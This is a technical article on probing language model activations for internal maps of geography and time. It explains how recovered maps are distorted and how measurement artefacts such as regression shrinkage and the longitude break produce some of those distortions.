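# Distortions in Language Models' Internal Maps of Geography and Time

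## What is recovered from a language model, and three readings of its errors

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It is trained on writing such as web pages, books and encyclopedia articles, not on maps, though some of that text contains coordinates and dates. Researchers can record the numbers the network computes while it processes the name of a town, then use a simple formula to estimate the town's latitude and longitude from them. The same method gives an approximate year of death from the name of a historical figure. Plotted together, thousands of these estimates form a rough world map or timeline.

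The maps of geography and time recovered from language models are distorted. Some regions are misplaced or blurred, and distant periods are crowded together. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these distortions. The model may have a mistaken picture of the world, it may accurately reflect unbalanced training text, or it may have no internal map at all, in which case the map is a product of the formula used to recover it. Most published numbers come from two model families released in 2023, Meta's Llama-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia, so a figure means little unless the model is named.

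### Tokens, layers and activations

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer builds this vocabulary beforehand from the most frequent strings in a sample of text. Common words get their own entries, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. The vocabulary already covers place names unevenly. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has single entries for London and Paris but none for Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, as Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*. BERT's vocabulary contains 46 of the United Kingdom's 67 cities with more than 100,000 people and two of Nigeria's 92, according to *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021).

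For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-2-7B. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens in the passage, and then a small network transforms the result for each token separately. The list of numbers at a given token after a given layer is called an activation.

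In Llama-2 and Pythia, information flows only from left to right, so the last token of a name is the only one whose activation can draw on the whole name. With Pythia's tokenizer, 97 per cent of the place and person names that Barenholtz (2026) tested in *World Properties without World Models* span more than one token, with a median of three. The model has to combine these tokens before information about the place can appear in its activations, so researchers usually take the activation at the last token and try several layers.

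### Probes and R²

A linear probe is a formula that turns an activation into a guess. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot a + b$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ the constant and $\hat{y}$ the guess, such as a latitude. A researcher collects activations for thousands of places with known coordinates and uses regression to find the weights that minimize the squared errors. The regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, because a formula with 4,096 adjustable numbers can otherwise fit chance patterns in the sample. A second set of weights predicts longitude. For people, a single set predicts the year of death. The researcher then tests the probe on names not used in the fitting, and the positions it assigns to them make up the recovered map or timeline.

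The probe only reads from the model and does not change it. But the researcher supplied the true coordinates when fitting the probe, so some of the geography in the map may come from the probe rather than the model. Much of the dispute is about how much the probe contributes.

The usual score for a probe is R², the share of the variance in true positions that its guesses account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

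In the denominator, $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does no better than always guessing the average latitude scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. R² makes errors seem smaller than they are, because the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the error from always guessing the average. A probe with an R² of 0.5 still makes errors 71 per cent as large as guessing the average would, and one with an R² of 0.9 makes errors 32 per cent as large. A single score for the whole planet also doesn't show where the errors fall, so a probe can misplace a small region badly and still have a high R².

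### Static embeddings

A static embedding is a fixed vector for a word, learned from co-occurrence statistics (counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other). Static embeddings are older and simpler than activations and don't depend on context, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank account". Researchers average the word vectors to represent a name of several words. GloVe and Word2Vec are two widely used sets of static embeddings.

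These vectors serve as a baseline because anything a probe recovers from them was already present in the statistics of words, with no network processing the name. Probes still recover a fair amount from them. On the same held-out places, Barenholtz got an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude from GloVe, against 0.88 for both from Llama-2-7B. The gap disappears with smaller and earlier language models. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Word2Vec often had the lowest error of all the models compared, and GPT-2 almost always had the highest. Louwerse and Benesh showed in 2012 that the co-occurrence table of the *Lord of the Rings* novels was enough to predict even the coordinates of fictional places in Middle-earth.

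Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI sell models that return a single vector for a whole text. This vector is also called an embedding, although a full network computes it using context. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used such vectors without training a probe. They subtracted the vectors of a few examples at one end of a scale from those at the other end, then ranked the remaining items along the resulting direction. The method recovers the order of items in time or space, but not their dates or coordinates. It is one of the few ways to check models that outsiders can access only through a paid interface.

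### A recovered map and a recovered timeline

A recovered map looks right at a coarse scale. In Barenholtz's rerun with Llama-2-7B, half of about 6,000 test places that have their own Wikipedia-based vector landed within 758 km of their true position, about the distance from London to Zurich. At that precision, the continents are recognisable but neighbouring countries overlap. The recovered timeline covers nearly 2,800 years, and half of the historical figures on it fall within 95 years of their actual death dates.

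The errors vary by region. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, mapped the errors of a probe on Pythia-1B. The probe did poorly in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and its errors were smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America. Decoupes and colleagues compared vectors directly, without a probe, and also found a distortion in Oceania, where the vectors of cities are too close to those of the rest of the world given how remote the cities are.

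In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had twelve models, including GPT-4o and members of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. The larger models rated years as more alike the further they lay from a reference year close to the present. Of the three distance formulas compared, the one that measures time on a logarithmic scale from 2025 best predicted the ratings of most models. That scale squeezes the early seventeenth century, putting 2005 and 2015 about 28 times as far apart as 1615 and 1625. The models gave these ratings in answer to a prompt, so the ratings show compression in the models' behaviour, and a timeline recovered by a probe may have a different shape.

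### Three readings

In the *wrong-map reading*, which is more or less the literal interpretation of such results, the model has an internal arrangement of places that works as a map, but parts of the map are false. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, the study that set off the current debate, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) argued that such a map exists. Decoupes and colleagues call it "misrepresentation" when distances between vectors do not match geographic distances.

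On the *skewed-text reading*, the map is distorted because the model has faithfully reproduced training text that covers the world unevenly. Godey and colleagues found that probes on Pythia models do better in countries whose names appear more often in the training data, although the correlation is mild and not significant for the smallest model. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) goes further and proves, for word-embedding models, that the statistics of language determine the shape of what a model learns. Places form a curved sheet and historical time a curved line, and similar shapes appear in larger models. If this is right, the search for the cause of a bend in the map should start with word counts.

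On the *no-map reading*, the model has no internal map, so the errors cannot be distortions of one. Towns in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so people use many of the same words when writing about them. A probe can learn which words go with which part of the world and place each town near the middle of its country, which produces something that roughly resembles a map. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility as an objection to their own result, noting that if a model stored only separate yes-or-no facts about which country a place is in, a probe could attach the right coordinates to each fact and supply all the geography itself.

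Barenholtz has worked out this alternative most fully. He argues that accurate decoding does not distinguish a map from a mass of word associations, though he does not claim that language models lack maps. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, argues more bluntly that correlating with space or time does not amount to representing either. *Position* (2024) adds a demonstration with an untrained network. A probe on its activations still predicted the coordinates of places, because the network's input included a noisy copy of them.

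### What each reading predicts

To test the three readings, a researcher can fit the probe without any French towns and then see where it places them. The whole country has to be left out because all three readings allow a probe that has seen a thousand French towns to place one more. If the model has a map, weights fitted on the rest of the world should also work for France, and the probe should place French towns near their true positions, or near whatever wrong positions they have on the model's map. If the model has only associations, the probe has no coordinates to attach to the French ones, and it should shift the towns towards countries that share vocabulary with France. The skewed-text reading predicts little about the effect of leaving France out, since this doesn't change the text, but it does imply that the probe will place thinly covered countries less accurately.

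A place can also be new to the model. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained models on descriptions of small areas and tested whether they could give the distance and direction between places that had not been paired in training. Such answers can be read off a map, but they are much harder to work out from knowing only which names go together.

The skewed-text reading makes its most precise prediction about changes to the training text. Decoupes and colleagues suspect that cities in under-represented regions seldom appear near one another in print and more often appear beside foreign cities. If so, adding text that mentions neighbouring towns together should move them closer together on the recovered map. The no-map reading predicts the same, because associations also come from text, so a successful repair of this kind would not distinguish the two readings.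 A better experiment would change the words around a place while leaving every statement about its location unchanged. Barenholtz found that the GloVe vectors of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places closer to the names of American universities. Rewriting every article about Ohio in British spelling should therefore move Ohio east if the model has only associations, but not if it has a map built from what people wrote about Ohio's location. The wrong-map reading alone does not predict the effect of changing the text, because it does not specify the source of the errors. They could persist in a model trained on perfectly balanced text if, for instance, the network were too small to hold the detail.

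The model's answers are a third source of evidence. If a model relies on a map with Oceania out of position, its answers about distances and directions in Oceania should contain matching errors. Altering the relevant activations should also change those answers. *More than Correlation* (2023) examines whether the spatial pattern has any causal role. On the no-map reading, correct answers come from remembered phrases and associations, and the errors in the probe's map need not resemble the errors in the answers.

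Matching distortions in the map and the answers would not show that either depends on the other, because skewed text could distort each separately. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, found that models underpredict certain countries when they generate text, and that this is closely associated with how rarely those countries appear in the training text. This pattern can be explained without an internal map. Answers can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the map. Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, asked models for the coordinates of French towns, and some Mistral and Llama models placed Brittany too far east because they left the minus sign off longitudes. Any comparison therefore has to distinguish a probe's guess from the coordinates a model states.

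The wrong-map and skewed-text readings can both be true, since a cartographer who accurately copies a bad survey still draws a wrong map. Decoupes and colleagues hold both views. They mainly suspect the training text and call the outcome "misrepresentation". The no-map reading is also compatible with skewed text, since word associations reflect any imbalance in the writing they come from. It conflicts only with the wrong-map reading, because a model without a map has nothing in it that could be false about where Oceania is. Evidence about the training text, however good, cannot show whether a model has a wrong map or no map. Answering that requires evidence about what the model does with the pattern inside it, together with a theory of content, meaning an account of what makes one thing stand for another.

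## Extracting a map and a timeline from activations

Testing any of the three readings requires a recovered map. Gurnee and Tegmark's procedure has become the usual way to make one, partly because they released their datasets and others have reused them.

### The six datasets

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three of dated items. For the world list, they took 39,585 towns, natural features and structures, including Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St Peter's Basilica, from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They kept only places whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, as a rough sign that a language model would have information about them. The US list has 29,997 places, including counties, zip codes and colleges, and the New York City list has 19,838, including schools, churches and bridges.

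The largest of the three temporal lists has 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The second has 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, each with its creator's name, and the third has 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

These lists are uneven in ways that can affect a recovered map. The world list leans towards English-speaking countries because it comes from English Wikipedia, and it has many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. About a quarter of its place names included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state, but the state is still in the model's input. For the historical figures, they took at most 350 people from each decade. The list is much smaller than the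 105,000 people this limit would allow over 300 decades, so many decades, presumably the ancient ones, fall well short of it.

### The prompt and the layer

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names through the three Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and through six smaller Pythia models. After every layer, they saved the activation at the last token of each name. In the basic set-up for Llama-2, only a beginning-of-text marker comes before the name.

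They also tested whether text in front of the name affects the probe's accuracy. Putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place name changed accuracy little or not at all, and so did a hint that the place was in New York. Ten random tokens in front of the name lowered accuracy more than they expected, and writing the names in capitals lowered it by a smaller amount. For headlines, accuracy improved notably when they added a full stop and used the activation there, which suggests that the model collects information about a sentence at its closing punctuation. Recovered maps are therefore hard to compare if the names had different text in front of them.

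Probe accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In Barenholtz's rerun on Llama-2-7B, a probe on the vector of a name's last token got an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.31 for year of death before the first layer. After layer 24 of 32, it got 0.88 and 0.78.

A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the best test score has used the test names to choose the layer, which can inflate the score. Gurnee and Tegmark reported their main scores at a fixed 60 per cent of each model's depth. Barenholtz chose the layer using names set aside from the training data. The two approaches gave nearly the same scores for Llama-2-7B, as one would expect where scores level off across layers.

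### Ridge regression and the split

Gurnee and Tegmark used a penalized fit called ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

$A$ is a table of activations with one row per name and one column per number in the activation, which makes 8,192 columns for Llama-2-70B. $Y$ holds the true positions, with latitude and longitude in two columns or dates in one. Each column of $W$ is a set of weights, and $AW$ is the table of predictions. The first term adds up the squared errors, and the second adds up the squared weights and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary linear regression. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights get smaller and the predictions move towards the average.

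The right-hand side gives the best weights in a single calculation, where $I$ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). The constant $b$ from the probe formula drops out if one first subtracts the column averages from $A$ and $Y$. To choose $\lambda$, Gurnee and Tegmark used leave-one-out cross-validation on the training names. For each candidate $\lambda$, they predicted each name's location or date from a fit to all the other names, then kept the $\lambda$ with the smallest error. An algebraic shortcut avoids refitting the probe thousands of times.

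For two of the lists, a random split into training and test names would make the probe's task too easy. The New York list contains many buildings from the same complex, such as LaGuardia airport, and a probe trained on one terminal could place another from the airport's name. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore put all the buildings in a complex into either the training set or the test set, and did the same with all the works of one creator. They did not group the main world split by country, so its test names come from countries that also appear in the training set. When they held out whole countries in a separate check, accuracy fell.

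### What the probes recover

The table gives the published R² for Llama-2 at 60 per cent depth, with linear and nonlinear probes. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 hidden units, so it can pick up curved relationships that a linear probe's weighted sum misses. The last column comes from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which predicted the same positions from spelling, without a language model, using only counts of the two- to four-character strings in each name.

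| List | 7B, linear | 7B, nonlinear | 13B, linear | 13B, nonlinear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear | Spelling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.61 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.46 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.60 |
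| Songs, films, books | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.45 |

Replications closely match the published linear scores. Barenholtz reproduced the Llama-2-7B values for world places and historical figures to within about 0.01, and Garg got 0.218 for New York against the published 0.219. Pythia models score lower, with Pythia-2.8B reaching 0.74 for places and 0.70 for year of death in Barenholtz's rerun. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the gap between the two families comes from the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia.

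Nonlinear probes improve on linear ones by 0.02 at most and sometimes do worse, most clearly on headlines with Llama-2-7B, where the extra flexibility probably led to overfitting. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that linear probes can decode both. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports no significant gain in R² for location from nonlinear probes, in models that process photographs.

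The spelling scores change how impressive the others look. Place names contain clues such as "Iowa's", and an R² of 0.61 for the whole world is a lot to get from fragments of words. Garg therefore asks what share of the remaining variance a probe accounts for:

$$U = \frac{R^2 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}$$

For world places, $U$ is 0.70 with Llama-2-7B and 0.77 with Llama-2-70B, so the activations contain a good deal of geography that the probe could not have learned from spelling. For historical figures, $U$ is 0.46 and 0.58, respectively. The advantage over spelling disappears for New York, where Llama-2-7B scores below spelling and Llama-2-70B's score of 0.359 is within the spelling score's margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did relatively best on New York and suggested that a big enough model might form a detailed map of a single city.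 But larger models may just make better use of borough names and street numbers, so these scores are not evidence of a city map.

A probe with thousands of weights can also memorize its training examples. To limit this, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to a few principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. With only a few components, the probe already put places and dates in roughly the right order, but R², which depends on the actual values, rose much more slowly as they added more. They took this to suggest that the model has its own coordinates for space and time, and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert them into degrees and years. But sorting places coarsely by region could produce the same early result, because that alone puts most pairs of places in the right order. The first few components mostly separated types of item, such as cities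 from landmarks. Barenholtz found that using 300 components in Llama-2-7B lowered the score only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death, so memorization with thousands of weights can't explain much of the score.

### Proximity error

Errors in kilometres are easy to understand but hard to compare between regions. An error of 500 km can move Boston past Philadelphia, while in Siberia the same error may leave a town closer to its true position than any other town on the map is. R² doesn't solve this problem, because it treats an error of a given number of degrees the same everywhere.

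Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also used *proximity error*. For a place $i$ with true position $y_i$ and predicted position $\hat{y}_i$, it is the fraction of all places that the probe puts closer to $y_i$ than it puts $i$ itself:

$$\text{PE}_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,j : d(\hat{y}_j, y_i) < d(\hat{y}_i, y_i)\,\}$$

Here $d$ is distance, $n$ is the number of places and $\#$ counts the places that meet the condition. A score of 0 means that no other place's prediction is closer to the true position, and random guessing gives 0.5. For the world list, the average over countries is 0.071 with Llama-2-7B, so for a typical target, about 71 out of 1,000 places would have predictions closer to its true position than its own prediction is. This average more than doubles when the fit excludes the country being scored. The average is also 0.071 with Llama-2-70B, so the larger model's gain in R² does not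 show up on a measure that gives each country equal weight. In New York, proximity error falls from 0.331 with the smallest model to 0.262 with the largest.

Proximity error depends on which places are on the list. England has many entries, so even a small error there puts many stations and villages between the predicted and true locations. A country with few entries can score well despite much larger errors in kilometres. Anyone comparing regions should report both proximity error and error in kilometres.

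### Flat maps, globes and other targets

A probe for latitude and longitude treats the world as a flat rectangle measured in degrees. At 60 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Oslo and Helsinki, a degree of longitude is half as long as at the equator, but the regression treats the two as equal. The rectangle also has an edge in the Pacific. Two neighbouring islands in Fiji can have longitudes of 179 and −179, which puts them 358 degrees apart on the rectangle. If their activations are similar, as one would expect, a linear probe cannot place both correctly.

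One remedy is to predict a point in three dimensions. On a globe of radius 1, a place with latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\theta$ has the coordinates

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\theta, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\theta, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

and the edge disappears. On the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, fitted such a probe to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model Meta released in 2024, using Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and activations from 70 per cent of the way through the model. On a held-out fifth of the places, the average distance between true and predicted positions was 535 miles (861 km), about as far as Paris is from Berlin.

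This number somewhat understates the error. jacob_drori first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model did not correctly answer which country they were in, and these are probably among the hardest to locate. The distance is also measured in a straight line through the Earth, which hardly matters for small errors but limits the largest to about 12,700 km, compared with 20,000 km over the surface. A linear probe can also put a place inside the Earth or above it, so one has to move the point to the surface before reading off a latitude and longitude.

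The post concludes that language models contain a good linear representation of a globe, as well as one of an atlas. But both probes read the same kind of activation, and a good fit to one target doesn't show that the model uses that format. A researcher can instead let the data choose the target. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, did this with a method called the Manifold Probe. It searches for a smooth function $f$ of the true position together with the weights that predict it, minimizing

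$$\sum_i \left( f(z_i) - w \cdot a_i - b \right)^2$$

plus penalties on large weights and on abrupt bends in $f$. Here $z_i$ is the true position or date and $a_i$ the activation. The method fixes the variance of $f$ at 1, since otherwise a function that is zero everywhere would win. It then looks for the next most predictable function that does not overlap with those already found.

Modell applied this to layer 16 of Llama-2-7B with 29,503 dated works and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. For time, the function that the activations best predicted was very close to the year itself. For space, they best predicted a function other than latitude or longitude. After a rotation that concentrates each function on as small an area as possible, many of the 32 leading spatial functions picked out single states, and the five leading temporal ones separated decades. The rotation favours compact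 patches but doesn't require them to follow state borders. A list of state labels would produce much the same picture, so the result supports the no-map reading at least as much as the others. It also means that latitude and longitude are partly the researcher's choice of axes, and forcing positions onto them may cause some of the bends in a recovered map.

### An axis built from a few examples

The seed-example method of Feuerstein and colleagues needs no fitting at all. It adds up the differences between $K$ pairs of seed vectors, such as those of late and early speeches, to get a direction $d$, and scores any other vector $c$ by the cosine of the angle between the two:

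$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - q_k), \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{c \cdot d}{\lVert c \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The main measure of success is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if every pair of items is in the right order and 0 if the order is random. A τ of 0.8 means that 90 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

For time, they ranked State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. With three pairs of seed speeches, τ was 0.79 for Voyage AI's voyage-lite-01 and 0.59 for OpenAI's ada-002. A single pair gave unstable scores. If the early seeds are Republican and the late ones Democratic, the axis measures party as well as time, so they also ranked each party's speeches separately. This raised τ for ada-002 to 0.72 for Republican presidents and 0.80 for Democratic ones. For voyage-lite-01, τ rose to 0.87 for Republicans but fell to 0.71 for Democrats.

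A larger test used newspaper articles from May 2020 to October 2025, averaged by day. Randomly chosen days worked well as seeds when Feuerstein and colleagues sorted them into earlier and later halves, but much worse when they assigned them arbitrarily, so the order of the seeds matters. The axis reliably ordered dates between its seeds but failed to order dates beyond them, and an axis built from nearby dates did better than one spanning the whole period. They conclude that the axis follows changes in news topics, and they don't claim to have found a general direction for time.

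For geography, they scored a set of well-known places using Google's text-embedding-004 and two pairs of seeds per axis. The scores matched longitude better (τ = 0.795) than latitude (τ = 0.615). To draw a map, they rescaled the scores to the true range of coordinates. Machu Picchu and Stonehenge appeared close to their real positions, but the Statue of Liberty appeared far from its own, perhaps because replicas stand in many countries or because "statue" and "liberty" are such common words.

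To test whether longitude forms a loop, as it does on the Earth, they also divided populated places into three arcs. The τ was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.848 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They take the last figure as a hint of a circular representation, but the hint is weak because three arcs ordered separately need not form a circle. Each name also came with its country, and the Pacific has few large cities, so separating American cities from East Asian ones would account for much of the 0.848.

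A seed axis needs only a handful of known positions, compared with thousands for a trained probe, so less of the geography can come from the fitting. But the axis also picks up every other difference between the seeds, and Feuerstein and colleagues list shifting topics, jargon and grammar as possible explanations for their temporal results. A trained probe is better at cancelling such differences because they vary across its thousands of training examples. It is also more useful for measuring distortions because it gives positions, whereas a seed axis gives only a ranking, which cannot show that two centuries are too close together.

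### Newer models

Several studies have tested models newer than Llama-2, which dates from 2023, but they also changed the method, so their results can't be compared directly with the 0.911 for Llama-2-70B. In *Concept Incongruence* (2025), time probes on Llama and Gemma models captured broad temporal order but not precise years. Within five-year windows, the rank correlation between predicted and true order was below 0.3. A probe can have this weakness and still reach a high R² on the historical figures, because their death dates span nearly three millennia. Li and colleagues ran linear probes on each layer of ten models, including some from the Qwen series, but they probed year numbers rather than the names of people or events.

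*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, on locations in Los Angeles and London. The models were first asked to describe locations from their coordinates. The descriptions from gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B matched the real ones less well than descriptions picked at random from Airbnb listings, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better than random. Chu and colleagues infer that the original models had limited knowledge of the two cities. They then trained the models further on location descriptions from the listings, and found signs of spatial organization when they probed the layers afterwards. Asking for descriptions is a different test from probing activations, but the result for the original models fits the poor scores for New York in Llama-2. A direct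 repeat of the world map would need the original names and train-test split, with a linear probe on a newer model with no extra geographic training.

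## Separating distortions made by the measurement

An imperfect probe would recover a distorted map of the world even if the language model's internal map were accurate. Regression pulls places towards the middle of the map, and the coordinate system, the names and the list of places also add distortions. Most of these distortions follow predictable patterns, so a researcher can check for them before attributing them to the model.

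### Shrinkage towards the average

A least-squares probe tends to predict positions too close to the average position of the places in its training set. If an activation leaves a town's longitude uncertain, a prediction nearer the average longitude has a smaller expected squared error, so minimising that error leads to weights that produce such predictions. The whole map therefore shrinks towards the average position.

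R² determines how much it shrinks. Suppose the probe has a constant $b$ and no penalty on large weights. Its errors $y-\hat{y}$ then have no correlation with its guesses $\hat{y}$, since otherwise a change in the weights would reduce the errors further. This makes the covariance between guesses and true positions (the average product of their deviations from their means) equal to the variance of the guesses:

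$$\text{Cov}(\hat{y}, y) = \text{Cov}(\hat{y}, \hat{y}) + \text{Cov}(\hat{y}, y - \hat{y}) = \text{Var}(\hat{y})$$

Dividing by the variance of the true positions gives the slope of the guesses on the true positions, meaning how far the guess moves on average when the true position moves by one degree:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{y}, y)}{\text{Var}(y)} = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{y})}{\text{Var}(y)} = R^2$$

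The last step holds because the variance of the true positions is the variance of the guesses plus the variance of the errors, so the ratio is the share of the variance that the probe accounts for. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) derives the same slope and gives the average error at a true position $y$ as $(R^2-1)(y-\bar{y})$. The average guess is therefore too low for positions above the mean and too high for positions below it.

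Llama-2-7B has an R² of 0.88, so a place 100 degrees from the dataset's mean longitude appears, on average, 88 degrees from it on the model's map. GloVe vectors reach an R² of 0.53 for longitude, which reduces that average distance to 53 degrees. The GloVe map is about 40 per cent narrower than the Llama-2 map only because GloVe predicts longitude less well.

If the timeline has an R² of 0.785 and the mean year of death is 1450, someone who died in 450, a thousand years before the mean, appears on average 785 years before it, near 665. A mean of 1450 is plausible. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five groups of roughly equal size, and the middle group died between 1386 and 1599, so the median is in that range. The long tail of ancient figures pulls the mean below the median.

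Shrinkage at a constant slope shortens every century by about 21 years, ancient or modern. It moves ancient figures a long way but doesn't compress antiquity more than the nineteenth century, so uneven compression needs another explanation, which could still lie in the measurement. The slope describes the best straight line, and Lee and Chen's formula for the error at each position also requires the average activation to change linearly with position. If it doesn't, the guesses can bend away from the line, and word statistics alone can bunch items at the ends of a range.

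More training places don't cure shrinkage. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, shows this for a single noisy input, using examples from astronomy. The predictions shrink by the factor

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_x/\sigma_{\text{range}})^2}$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the spread of the noise and $\sigma_{\text{range}}$ the spread of the signal. The size of the sample does not appear in it. The factor is 0.99 when the signal varies ten times as much as the noise and 0.5 when they vary equally. In an activation, whatever the model computes about a town apart from its location can act as noise, though a probe with thousands of inputs can cancel some of it.

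The ridge penalty shrinks the map further. It multiplies the contribution of each principal component by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s^2$ is the sum of the activations' squared deviations along that component, so components along which activations vary little shrink the most. If the differences between neighbouring towns lie mainly in such components, the penalty blurs local detail more than it blurs continents. With a penalty, the slope on the training data falls below R², so it is safer to measure the slope on held-out names than to infer it from R². A penalized probe without a constant also tends to pull guesses towards zero latitude and longitude, a point in the Gulf of Guinea, instead of towards the average location.

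### Correcting for shrinkage

Researchers who estimate people's ages from brain scans have the same problem and usually correct for it. *Bias-adjustment in neuroimaging-based brain age frameworks* describes a method from Cole and colleagues. They fit a line to the predicted ages against the true ages in the training data, then subtract the line's intercept from each new prediction and divide the result by the slope. In the timeline example, the slope is 0.785 and the intercept is 312, so the correction moves 665 back to 450. A probe that overfits has a slope too close to 1 on its own training names, so the line should be fitted to cross-validated predictions.

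The correction also enlarges the random errors. With an R² of 0.88, the typical error rises only from 35 to 37 per cent of the spread in true positions. With an R² of 0.53, it rises from 69 to 94 per cent, which obscures most of the map. Lee and Chen instead force the slope to be 1 and the intercept 0 while fitting the weights. This also increases the squared error on the training data, because ordinary least squares already makes that error as small as possible.

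A correction that appears to make predictions more accurate may have used the true answers. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, predicted ages had a slope of 0.77 and an R² of 0.76, much as the rule predicts. After correction, their correlation with the true ages rose from 0.87 to 0.92. A fixed rescaling cannot change a correlation, so the correction probably used each participant's true age. Correcting a recovered map in the same way would copy real geography into it.

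A safer option is to leave the recovered map alone and shrink the true map by the measured slope. Any remaining differences between the two can't come from uniform shrinkage. The shrinkage itself isn't a fault in the guesses. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) points out that the same scatter of points has a slope of 1 when one fits the true values against the predicted ones. For example, the places that an unpenalized probe puts 88 degrees from the mean are, on average, actually 88 degrees from it.

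### The break in longitude

A probe can place a Pacific island on the other side of the world because the edge of the flat map runs between neighbouring islands in Fiji. Islands at 175 degrees east and 175 degrees west are 10 degrees apart, but their numerical targets, 175 and −175, differ by 350. If their activations are nearly the same, the guess with the smallest total squared error is the average of the two targets, which is 0, the longitude of Greenwich. Fitting such targets also changes the weights the probe uses for every other place.

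The break can also affect the scoring. When Barenholtz fitted a probe on Pythia-2.8B without Oceania, the median longitude error there was 181 degrees. No two places on Earth are more than 180 degrees of longitude apart, so this figure must come from subtracting the longitudes without checking whether the other way around the globe is shorter. This method gives an error of 350 degrees for an island that the probe places 10 degrees away across the break. Reports of large errors in Oceania therefore need a check on how the researchers measured distance.

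*More than Correlation* replaces the squared error in degrees with the distance over the Earth's surface:

$$d = 2r\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2} + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\Delta\theta}{2}}$$

Here $r$ is the Earth's radius, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the true and predicted latitudes, and $\Delta\varphi$ and $\Delta\theta$ are the differences in latitude and longitude. In maps recovered from GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, squared error made countries shapeless and mixed Chinese cities with Japanese ones. With surface distance, cities fell within their own countries and the countries separated. Both maps used the same activations and the same kind of probe, so the blurring came from the squared error, not from the model.

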